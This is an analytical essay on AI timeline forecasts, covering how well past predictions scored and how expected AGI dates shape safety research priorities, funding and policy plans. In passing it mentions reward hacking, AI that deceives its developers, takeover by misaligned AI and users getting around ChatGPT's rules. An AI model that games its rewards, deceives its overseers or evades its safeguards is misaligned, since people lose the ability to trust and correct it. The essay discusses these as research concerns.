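Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded their scenario in early 2026, and the results were uneven. They predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company. They expected the leader to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, and by September 2026 the gap had grown. Todd notes that Anthropic was then earning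 about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest company.

The overall figure for the pace depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average these results. Their headline figure of 65% gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. To their credit, they chose the less flattering figure, but they were still assessing their own predictions.

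Kokotajlo also published a year-by-year forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, who worked with him on *AI 2027*, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as wrong.

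Company leaders have mostly missed on the early side. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Four of those five were wrong, and three of the four came from heads of AI companies:

- Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
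- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

Amodei's prediction was wrong even for his own company, since Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of its code. Still, 80% five months after the deadline is fairly close. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18 months.

The fourth failure was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them. The ledger counts this as wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is good evidence against Hinton's advice but little evidence about his prediction, since hospitals may keep hiring radiologists after AI can read scans as well as they do.

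The one success came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who bet Paul Christiano that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A version of Google's Gemini did so that summer. Five results are too few to rank anyone, and the ledger is by design a collection of the most prominent predictions, so it has the same weakness as the famous quotations from Simon and Minsky.

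### Where caution was right

Most forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. People who expect AGI early often made the same forecast, so this result does little to favor the more cautious forecasters. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". The two groups' economic forecasts differ mostly for 2030 or later.

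The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected too much public alarm. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did. But AI use at work and AI revenue both grew faster than most people predicted. So cautious forecasts have been right about the wider economy and public opinion, but not about whether people would use AI or pay for it.

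### From milestones to human-level AI

The size of these errors can't be used to adjust the forecast date for human-level AI. AI solved a famous mathematical problem in about one-seventeenth of the time that researchers in the AI Impacts survey had expected. In 2023 the same survey gave a 24-year wait for HLMI. Dividing that by 17 gives about 17 months, which would have put HLMI in early 2025, and it did not arrive then.

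Chess is the classic example of reading too much into a milestone. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, some early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. Even if Simon had correctly predicted that a computer would become chess champion in 1997, he would have learned almost nothing about when a machine could run an office. Mathematics may be a similar case, because mathematical work is unusually easy to check.

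The questions that forecasters can score are also a biased selection. A good question needs a clear test with a numerical result, and AI companies can train their models on tasks of that kind. Nobody has been scoring forecasts of how well AI comforts a patient or manages a difficult employee, so the record probably overstates how far people have underestimated AI in general. The milestones aren't independent either. A forecaster who missed the faster trend after 2024 would have predicted slower progress than occurred in mathematics, programming and time horizons, so one mistake would be counted as three.

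In Epoch AI's results, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on the survey as a whole. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy on these milestones therefore doesn't show which group is right about human-level AI. Epoch AI points out that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores mean.

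The record supports expecting faster technical progress than most people did in 2024 and 2025. How much that should change a forecaster's date depends on what else they are unsure about. Suppose that in early 2025 Omar thought the faster trend was as likely to end as to continue. He saw a 60% chance of HLMI by 2040 if it continued and 20% if it ended, so his overall probability was 40%. After the past 18 months, he is 90% sure the trend will continue, which raises his probability to 56%. That is a large change, but more benchmark results of the same kind can never take him above 60%, because the rest of his doubt is about robots and learning on the job, which FrontierMath doesn't test.

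Some forecasts of larger events can be checked soon. Redwood Research put the chance that Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 would come true at about 6%. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which will be another test. If one forecaster gives that a 60% chance and another gives it 10%, its arrival would favor the first by six to one. If 2027 passed without it, and without a slowdown, that would favor the second by only 90 to 40, or a little over two to one.

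## How do expected dates shape research priorities?

Research that prepares for an event has to produce usable results before the event happens. A twelve-year program starting in 2026 might develop a theory of how AI systems form goals and turn it into tools that companies can use. It would finish in 2038, five years after Priya's median date for AGI (2033) and nine years before Quentin's (2047). Priya's date was the median among safety leaders at the 2026 summit and Quentin's was the median among machine learning researchers in 2023, though the two groups were forecasting different events.

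Priya might seem bound to call the program useless, since it ends five years after her median date. But a median isn't a deadline. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each of them thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in every year that begins without it. The chance that a project finishes first is then

0.5^(years the project takes ÷ years until the median date)

| Length of project | Chance of finishing before AGI, according to Priya | According to Quentin |
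|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 74% | 91% |
| 5 years | 61% | 85% |
| 12 years | 30% | 67% |
| 20 years | 14% | 52% |

The twelve-year program is worth a little over twice as much to Quentin as to Priya. Both might fund it if they had no better use for the money, but they disagree when they have to choose between projects. Suppose the same team could instead do a three-year project that would be half as useful if finished in time. Priya should prefer the short project, because a 74% chance of half the benefit is better than a 30% chance of all of it. Quentin should prefer the long one. The long program would have to be at least 2.4 times as useful as the short one for Priya to choose it, but only 1.35 times as useful for Quentin.

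In practice, a team that runs out of time may still leave something useful behind. AI might also do much of the research, so twelve years of work could take far less time. In their memos for the summit, some attendees treated automated alignment research as a workable strategy, while others doubted that it differed much from building superintelligence and hoping for the best. Automated research helps Priya only if AI good enough to do the research arrives some time before dangerous AI.

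### Preparing for a date you think unlikely

Preparing for early AI can make sense even if late AI is much more likely. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for two scenarios, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives by 2035 and one in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. If AI comes late, many more people will have worked on making it safe by then, so one extra researcher today adds proportionally less.

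How much less depends on how hard the problem is, and nobody knows whether it needs ten years of a researcher's time or ten thousand. Cotton-Barratt therefore assumes that each doubling of the total work raises the chance of success by about the same amount. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will get a tenth of the total. The value of extra work on early AI, divided by its value on late AI, comes out as

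(chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI) × (how well aimed today's work on early AI is ÷ how well aimed today's work on late AI is) × (total work late AI will get ÷ total work early AI will get)

The middle term is there because people can see a nearby problem more clearly. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked, estimated each term, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by their estimates extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though they thought early AI less than a quarter as likely.

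This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially and a 1% increase today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. The extra decades before late AI then no longer reduce the value of working on it today. That value depends instead on the probability of each scenario and how much work it has already received. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much as early AI. The value of work on early AI relative to late AI is therefore 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between the two models, and tentatively concluded that people should do more about early AI.

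These estimates are very rough. Most came from only five people, who disagreed a great deal. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every term and 153 with the highest.

The probabilities have also changed since 2015. Of the safety leaders at the summit, 73% now put the chance of AGI by 2035, the end of Cotton-Barratt's early period, at 50% or more. For someone who gives 60% to that period and 30% to the next 50 years, the first term is 2 instead of 0.22. If the other inputs are unchanged, the ratio in favor of work on early AI is then 30 to one in the first model and six to one in the second.

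But the other inputs must have changed too, because so many people now work on early AI. If early AI has received three times as much work as late AI, rather than a third as much, the second model gives 2 × ⅓, or about 0.67, and late AI is again the higher priority. A person who expects AGI soon can therefore still have a good reason to prepare for it arriving late, if nearly everyone else who expects it soon is preparing for the early case.

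### The case for waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that most direct work on AI risk should wait. He compared distant problems to distant objects, which are hard to see clearly. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safe may learn that another risk mattered more, that another part of the problem was the critical one, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

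Some work benefits from starting early, though. An hour spent persuading other people to join might produce a hundred hours of their work, whatever the most important problem turns out to be. Ord therefore wanted people to spend the next decade mostly on working out priorities, building skills and attracting others, and to leave most technical research until afterwards. He allowed exceptions, such as research with many stages that must be done in order, or early results that would make the subject respectable.

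That advice depended on the medians from Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2040 for everyone and 2050 for the most cited authors, which Ord took to mean that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. For someone who expects AGI in 2033, the same reasoning supports the opposite advice. Researchers are close enough to the problem to see what it involves, and a student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish only two years before that date.

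Ord himself doesn't expect AI to transform the world that soon. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he thought it was likely a decade away. He has also argued this year that people already working on AI risk are neglecting slow projects. His example is writing and publishing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option needs five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for when AI might arrive.

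If human-level AI arrives late, the world will also have changed by then. In 2035 the United States will be in the second presidential term after the current one, other companies may lead the field, and AI may work differently. Plans built around today's companies and politicians would then lose much of their value.

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of this but replied that most people should still concentrate on early dates. He thinks AI would be more dangerous if it came early, and that it is easier to design something useful for a world that resembles the present one. He also expects work aimed at early dates to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late dates would be if AI comes early. This last point is plausible for some kinds of work. A company could keep using a good system for monitoring AI agents for many years, whereas a half-finished theory would be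 little help in 2028. The point is less plausible for methods that depend on details of current models, such as reading the reasoning they write out, since developers may change those details within a year or two.

### What the summit's attendees wanted

The survey of safety leaders gives some direct evidence that dates and priorities are related. Before the February 2026 summit, the organizers asked attendees whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The highest average, +0.78, was for the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on it. Work on making the long-term future better, rather than only preventing disaster, averaged +0.51.

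Responses on takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most associated with the field, averaged −0.14. This surprised the organizers, who traced it almost entirely to people with later dates. Respondents whose 50% date for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on the problem, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards spending less.

Cotton-Barratt's reasoning would predict a split like this. If AGI is six years away, few other people will have time to work on alignment, so each extra researcher matters more. If it is fifteen years away, alignment may get plenty of attention anyway, and another problem may need the money more. But people who expected AGI sooner also tended, weakly, to think a catastrophe more likely, so some of them may have wanted more alignment work because they thought alignment was hard, whatever the date.

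The wording of the question also makes the answers hard to interpret. A reader pointed out that some respondents may have imagined the whole field growing, which would let them ask for more of everything, while others may have imagined dividing a fixed budget. One respondent said their answers mostly reflected which problems were neglected. So someone who voted for less work on misaligned AI may still consider it a serious danger.

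Attendees also picked up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. One respondent wanted to prepare society to respond strongly if a serious but survivable AI accident happens. Such work can be useful quickly if the accident comes soon. But the organizers didn't publish these choices by expected date, so the results can't show whether people chose political work because they thought time was short.

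### Changing the date itself

If preparation needs more time than a forecast allows, another option is to delay advanced AI. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a detailed scenario in which governments do this. The *AI 2040* announcement explains that the group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments jointly delay it until 2040.

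According to Axios' *First look* at the proposal, based partly on interviews with two of its six authors, the major powers would agree to slow down in a way that each could verify. Several companies in several countries would then move towards superintelligence slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo wants them to publish everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders can check their safety work. His co-author Thomas Larsen hopes to spread the last stretch of development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to an arms control deal, in which neither side has to worry that the other is cutting corners.

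Under this plan, a twelve-year research program would finish two years before superintelligence instead of eight years after it. Kokotajlo's case for the plan relies on this kind of extra time. According to the summary of his interview in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current path won't allow enough. Governments would also have longer to deal with mass unemployment and with the power that a few companies and countries would otherwise gain. He thinks economic output might double every year even during the slowdown.

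People who expect AGI late have less reason to support such a deal, because there may be nothing for it to delay. They still have some reason, since Quentin's median of 2047 implies a 37% chance of AGI before 2040 on the simple assumption used earlier.

A treaty needs time too. One reader of the announcement doubted the scenario's politics because it seems to assume that American leaders will have accepted the safety community's picture of a race to superintelligence by 2028. The reader thought the scenario had overlooked the possibility that a frightened government would take over the AI companies instead. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence has moved to 2027. If he is right, governments would have about a year to negotiate and enforce the agreement, and a plan that depends on leaders changing their minds by 2028 would come too late. He and his colleagues knew the politics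 were unpromising when they published, but thought they should recommend what would be best even if their audience probably wouldn't listen.

### Presentists and futurists

The split between AI ethics and AI safety is older than these plans. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists", who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on AI that could later transform the world. He traced the futurists back to I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky. The presentists emerged after the early predictions failed, when most researchers turned to narrow systems that worked.

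Some of the disagreement over whether to worry about future AI was plainly about dates. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, suggested in 2016 that AI more than 25 years away wasn't worth attention, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that it could be. Machine learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 but only 24 years away in 2023, just close enough to merit attention by Etzioni's standard.

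Expected dates don't explain the whole split between futurists and presentists. Many futurists start from the idea that all lives matter equally, including those of people not yet born. Since far more people could live in the future than are alive now, even a small chance that AI ends humanity in a century or two would outweigh most present problems. Someone who reasons this way will care about AI risk whether the date is 2033 or 2150. Many presentists have reasons that don't depend on dates either. Baum mentions software that American courts used to assess offenders and that led to harsher sentences for Black people. Someone could expect AGI in 2033 and still think it urgent to help people in prison today. Baum adds that nanotechnology researchers divided along similar lines, with most wanting money and attention for near-term work.

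When human-level AI is expected soon, the case for AI safety depends less on concern for distant generations. Häggström used to rely on that concern when arguing for AI safety. He still thinks the argument is sound, but now considers it a needlessly roundabout way to persuade people who, in his view, could themselves be killed by AI within years.

### Attempts at a bridge

Baum proposed dividing the field instead by whether people pursue AI for its intellectual interest or for the good of society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could work together on persuading more researchers to care about the effects of their work, on techniques that make any AI more beneficial, and on policy. He thought they should often lead with near-term AI, because it interests more people.

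Others have tried to find common ground between the near-term and long-term camps without redefining them. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), stressed how much the two sets of concerns overlap. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For instance, one person might want outside experts to inspect AI systems before release because the systems may discriminate, and another because they may deceive their developers. Both can support the same law without agreeing on which danger is greater or when human-level AI will arrive.

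In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to placing all research on one line from near-term to long-term. They separated four questions that the line mixes together: how capable the AI is, when its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. This helps to describe research on AI in nuclear command systems, which concerns existing technology but possible harm as extreme as any that futurists fear. Early expected dates for human-level AI make the labels more confusing, and are why Häggström wants to stop calling AI safety "long-term."

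The most practical argument for cooperation came from Scott Alexander in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Users had quickly found ways around the rules meant to stop it from producing racist abuse or drug recipes. Alexander, whom Häggström quotes with approval, argued that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them face the same problem, because companies don't know how to control their systems. This is a good argument for sharing technical work, but it does less to remove the distrust between the groups. Émile Torres, for example, suspects that even safety researchers who now call for a slowdown would join the race to superintelligence once they thought alignment was solved.

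### What machine ethicists chose to study

Machine ethicists mostly work on how to give machines moral principles, and few of their projects depend on when human-level AI arrives. Vishwanath and Slavkovik collect examples that include a version of Kant's ethics written in a formal logic of duties, a proposal for compassionate AI in healthcare, and small simulated worlds in which an agent learns to pursue its own goal without violating an ethical one. Alignment researchers are more likely to study how training goes wrong, as in reward hacking, where an AI finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted.

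A small simulated world is a sensible place to start if there will be time to move on to harder ones. Quentin could reasonably fund such a program, while Priya would want to know what it could contribute by 2030. Machine ethicists have published hardly any dates for human-level AI, and their field's origins in moral philosophy are enough to explain its interest in moral theories, so we shouldn't conclude that they chose these subjects because they expected human-level AI late.

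The difference is also shrinking. Some researchers now train language models to make ethical choices in text-based stories, and the creators of Delphi, a model that predicts Americans' moral judgments, describe their work as both machine ethics and alignment. Vishwanath and Slavkovik think neither field is closer to making AI behave ethically. In their view, machine ethicists can't agree on a moral theory, and alignment researchers who rely on human consensus have to decide whose values to include and what to do when those values change.

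### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Such complaints rest on the assumption that present and future risks compete for limited attention. Häggström expected to find both sides making this complaint, but found that it came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. He points out that attention need not be limited in this way. Warnings about extinction might make people more interested in AI's dangers generally, and some of that interest might reach AI ethics.

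He cites two early studies. Erich Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023, after GPT-4 and two open letters put extinction in the news that spring. But ChatGPT had made people more interested in everything to do with AI, so AI ethics might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Daniel Friedrich avoided this problem with an experiment. He found that people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on AI ethics.

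Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published much larger experiments in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

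This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or privacy. It is weaker evidence about whether existential risk draws money and political time away from those issues. People can worry about both, but a foundation can't spend the same grant twice, and a legislative committee may have time for only one AI bill in a session. Reading a few headlines is also very different from seeing years of news coverage. A better test would follow the budgets of particular funders and the agendas of particular regulators before and after they became interested in existential risk.

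### What worries AI researchers most

AI researchers seem to worry mostly about harms from AI much like today's. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into about fifty categories.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
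| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative dangers, but the figure depends on how they drew the categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment, and writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Combining existential risk with the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment gives 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. That total is probably too high, because an answer could fall into more than one category and some of the worries about alignment concerned decisions that AI already makes.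 Other categories would also grow if merged. For example, nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

People can also take a danger seriously even if another worries them more. Many of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A researcher who gave that answer could still have told the London team that misinformation worried them most, because it is already happening. The two surveys are therefore compatible, but quoting only one would mislead readers.

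The London team also asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining the term. Just over half of respondents agreed and about a quarter disagreed, and the two groups had somewhat different worries.

| Greatest worry | Among those who think AGI is inevitable | Among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

Beliefs about AGI therefore go with different priorities in this much broader group too. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk as their main worry, but the difference was small in absolute terms, since 95% of them were most worried about something else. They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. However, thinking AGI inevitable doesn't mean expecting it soon, and someone who expects it in 2200 could agree that it is inevitable.

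### Do priorities also shape forecasts?

Research priorities probably also influence expected dates. Someone who has spent ten years on biased hiring software would find it awkward to conclude that something else will soon matter more, and someone who has spent that time preparing for superintelligence would find it just as awkward to conclude that it is a century away. This can affect which arguments they find convincing even if they are honest.

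Many AI ethicists begin their talks by joking that they won't be discussing the Terminator films. The joke may at first only be a way to sound sensible, but Häggström speculates that speakers who repeat it enough come to believe the whole subject is silly. He offers no evidence about particular people, and repetition could also convince safety researchers that time is nearly up, if they open every talk by saying so.

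Concern for reputation also affects what researchers choose to work on. Baum quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson on colleagues who avoided work on human-level AI because they might "risk losing our respectability". Someone with that fear has reason to give a late date, or none. Cotton-Barratt noticed a similar pressure on people who prepare for unlikely early AI. If they correctly give it a 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that they will later look as if they wasted their time. Some may avoid the embarrassment by choosing other work, and then find it comfortable to believe that the chance was always zero.

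People may also choose which date to publicize based on what they want others to do. Eli Lifland has said that when he agreed to set *AI 2027* in 2027, he gave some weight to warning people how soon things could change, though he isn't sure this affected his decision. The setting was a year earlier than Kokotajlo's median by then and well before Lifland's. Lifland also published his own later date, so any effect was on the story and not on his forecast, but readers who knew only the title couldn't tell that the two dates differed.

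The summit survey can't separate these effects, because attendees gave their dates and their priorities at the same time. The organizers could learn more by asking the same people again now that METR's report on Anthropic has moved so many forecasts. If attendees whose dates have moved to 2032 or earlier now also want more work on misaligned AI, dates probably influence priorities. If the people who already wanted more of that work in February have moved their dates furthest in response to the report, their priorities are probably affecting how they read the evidence.
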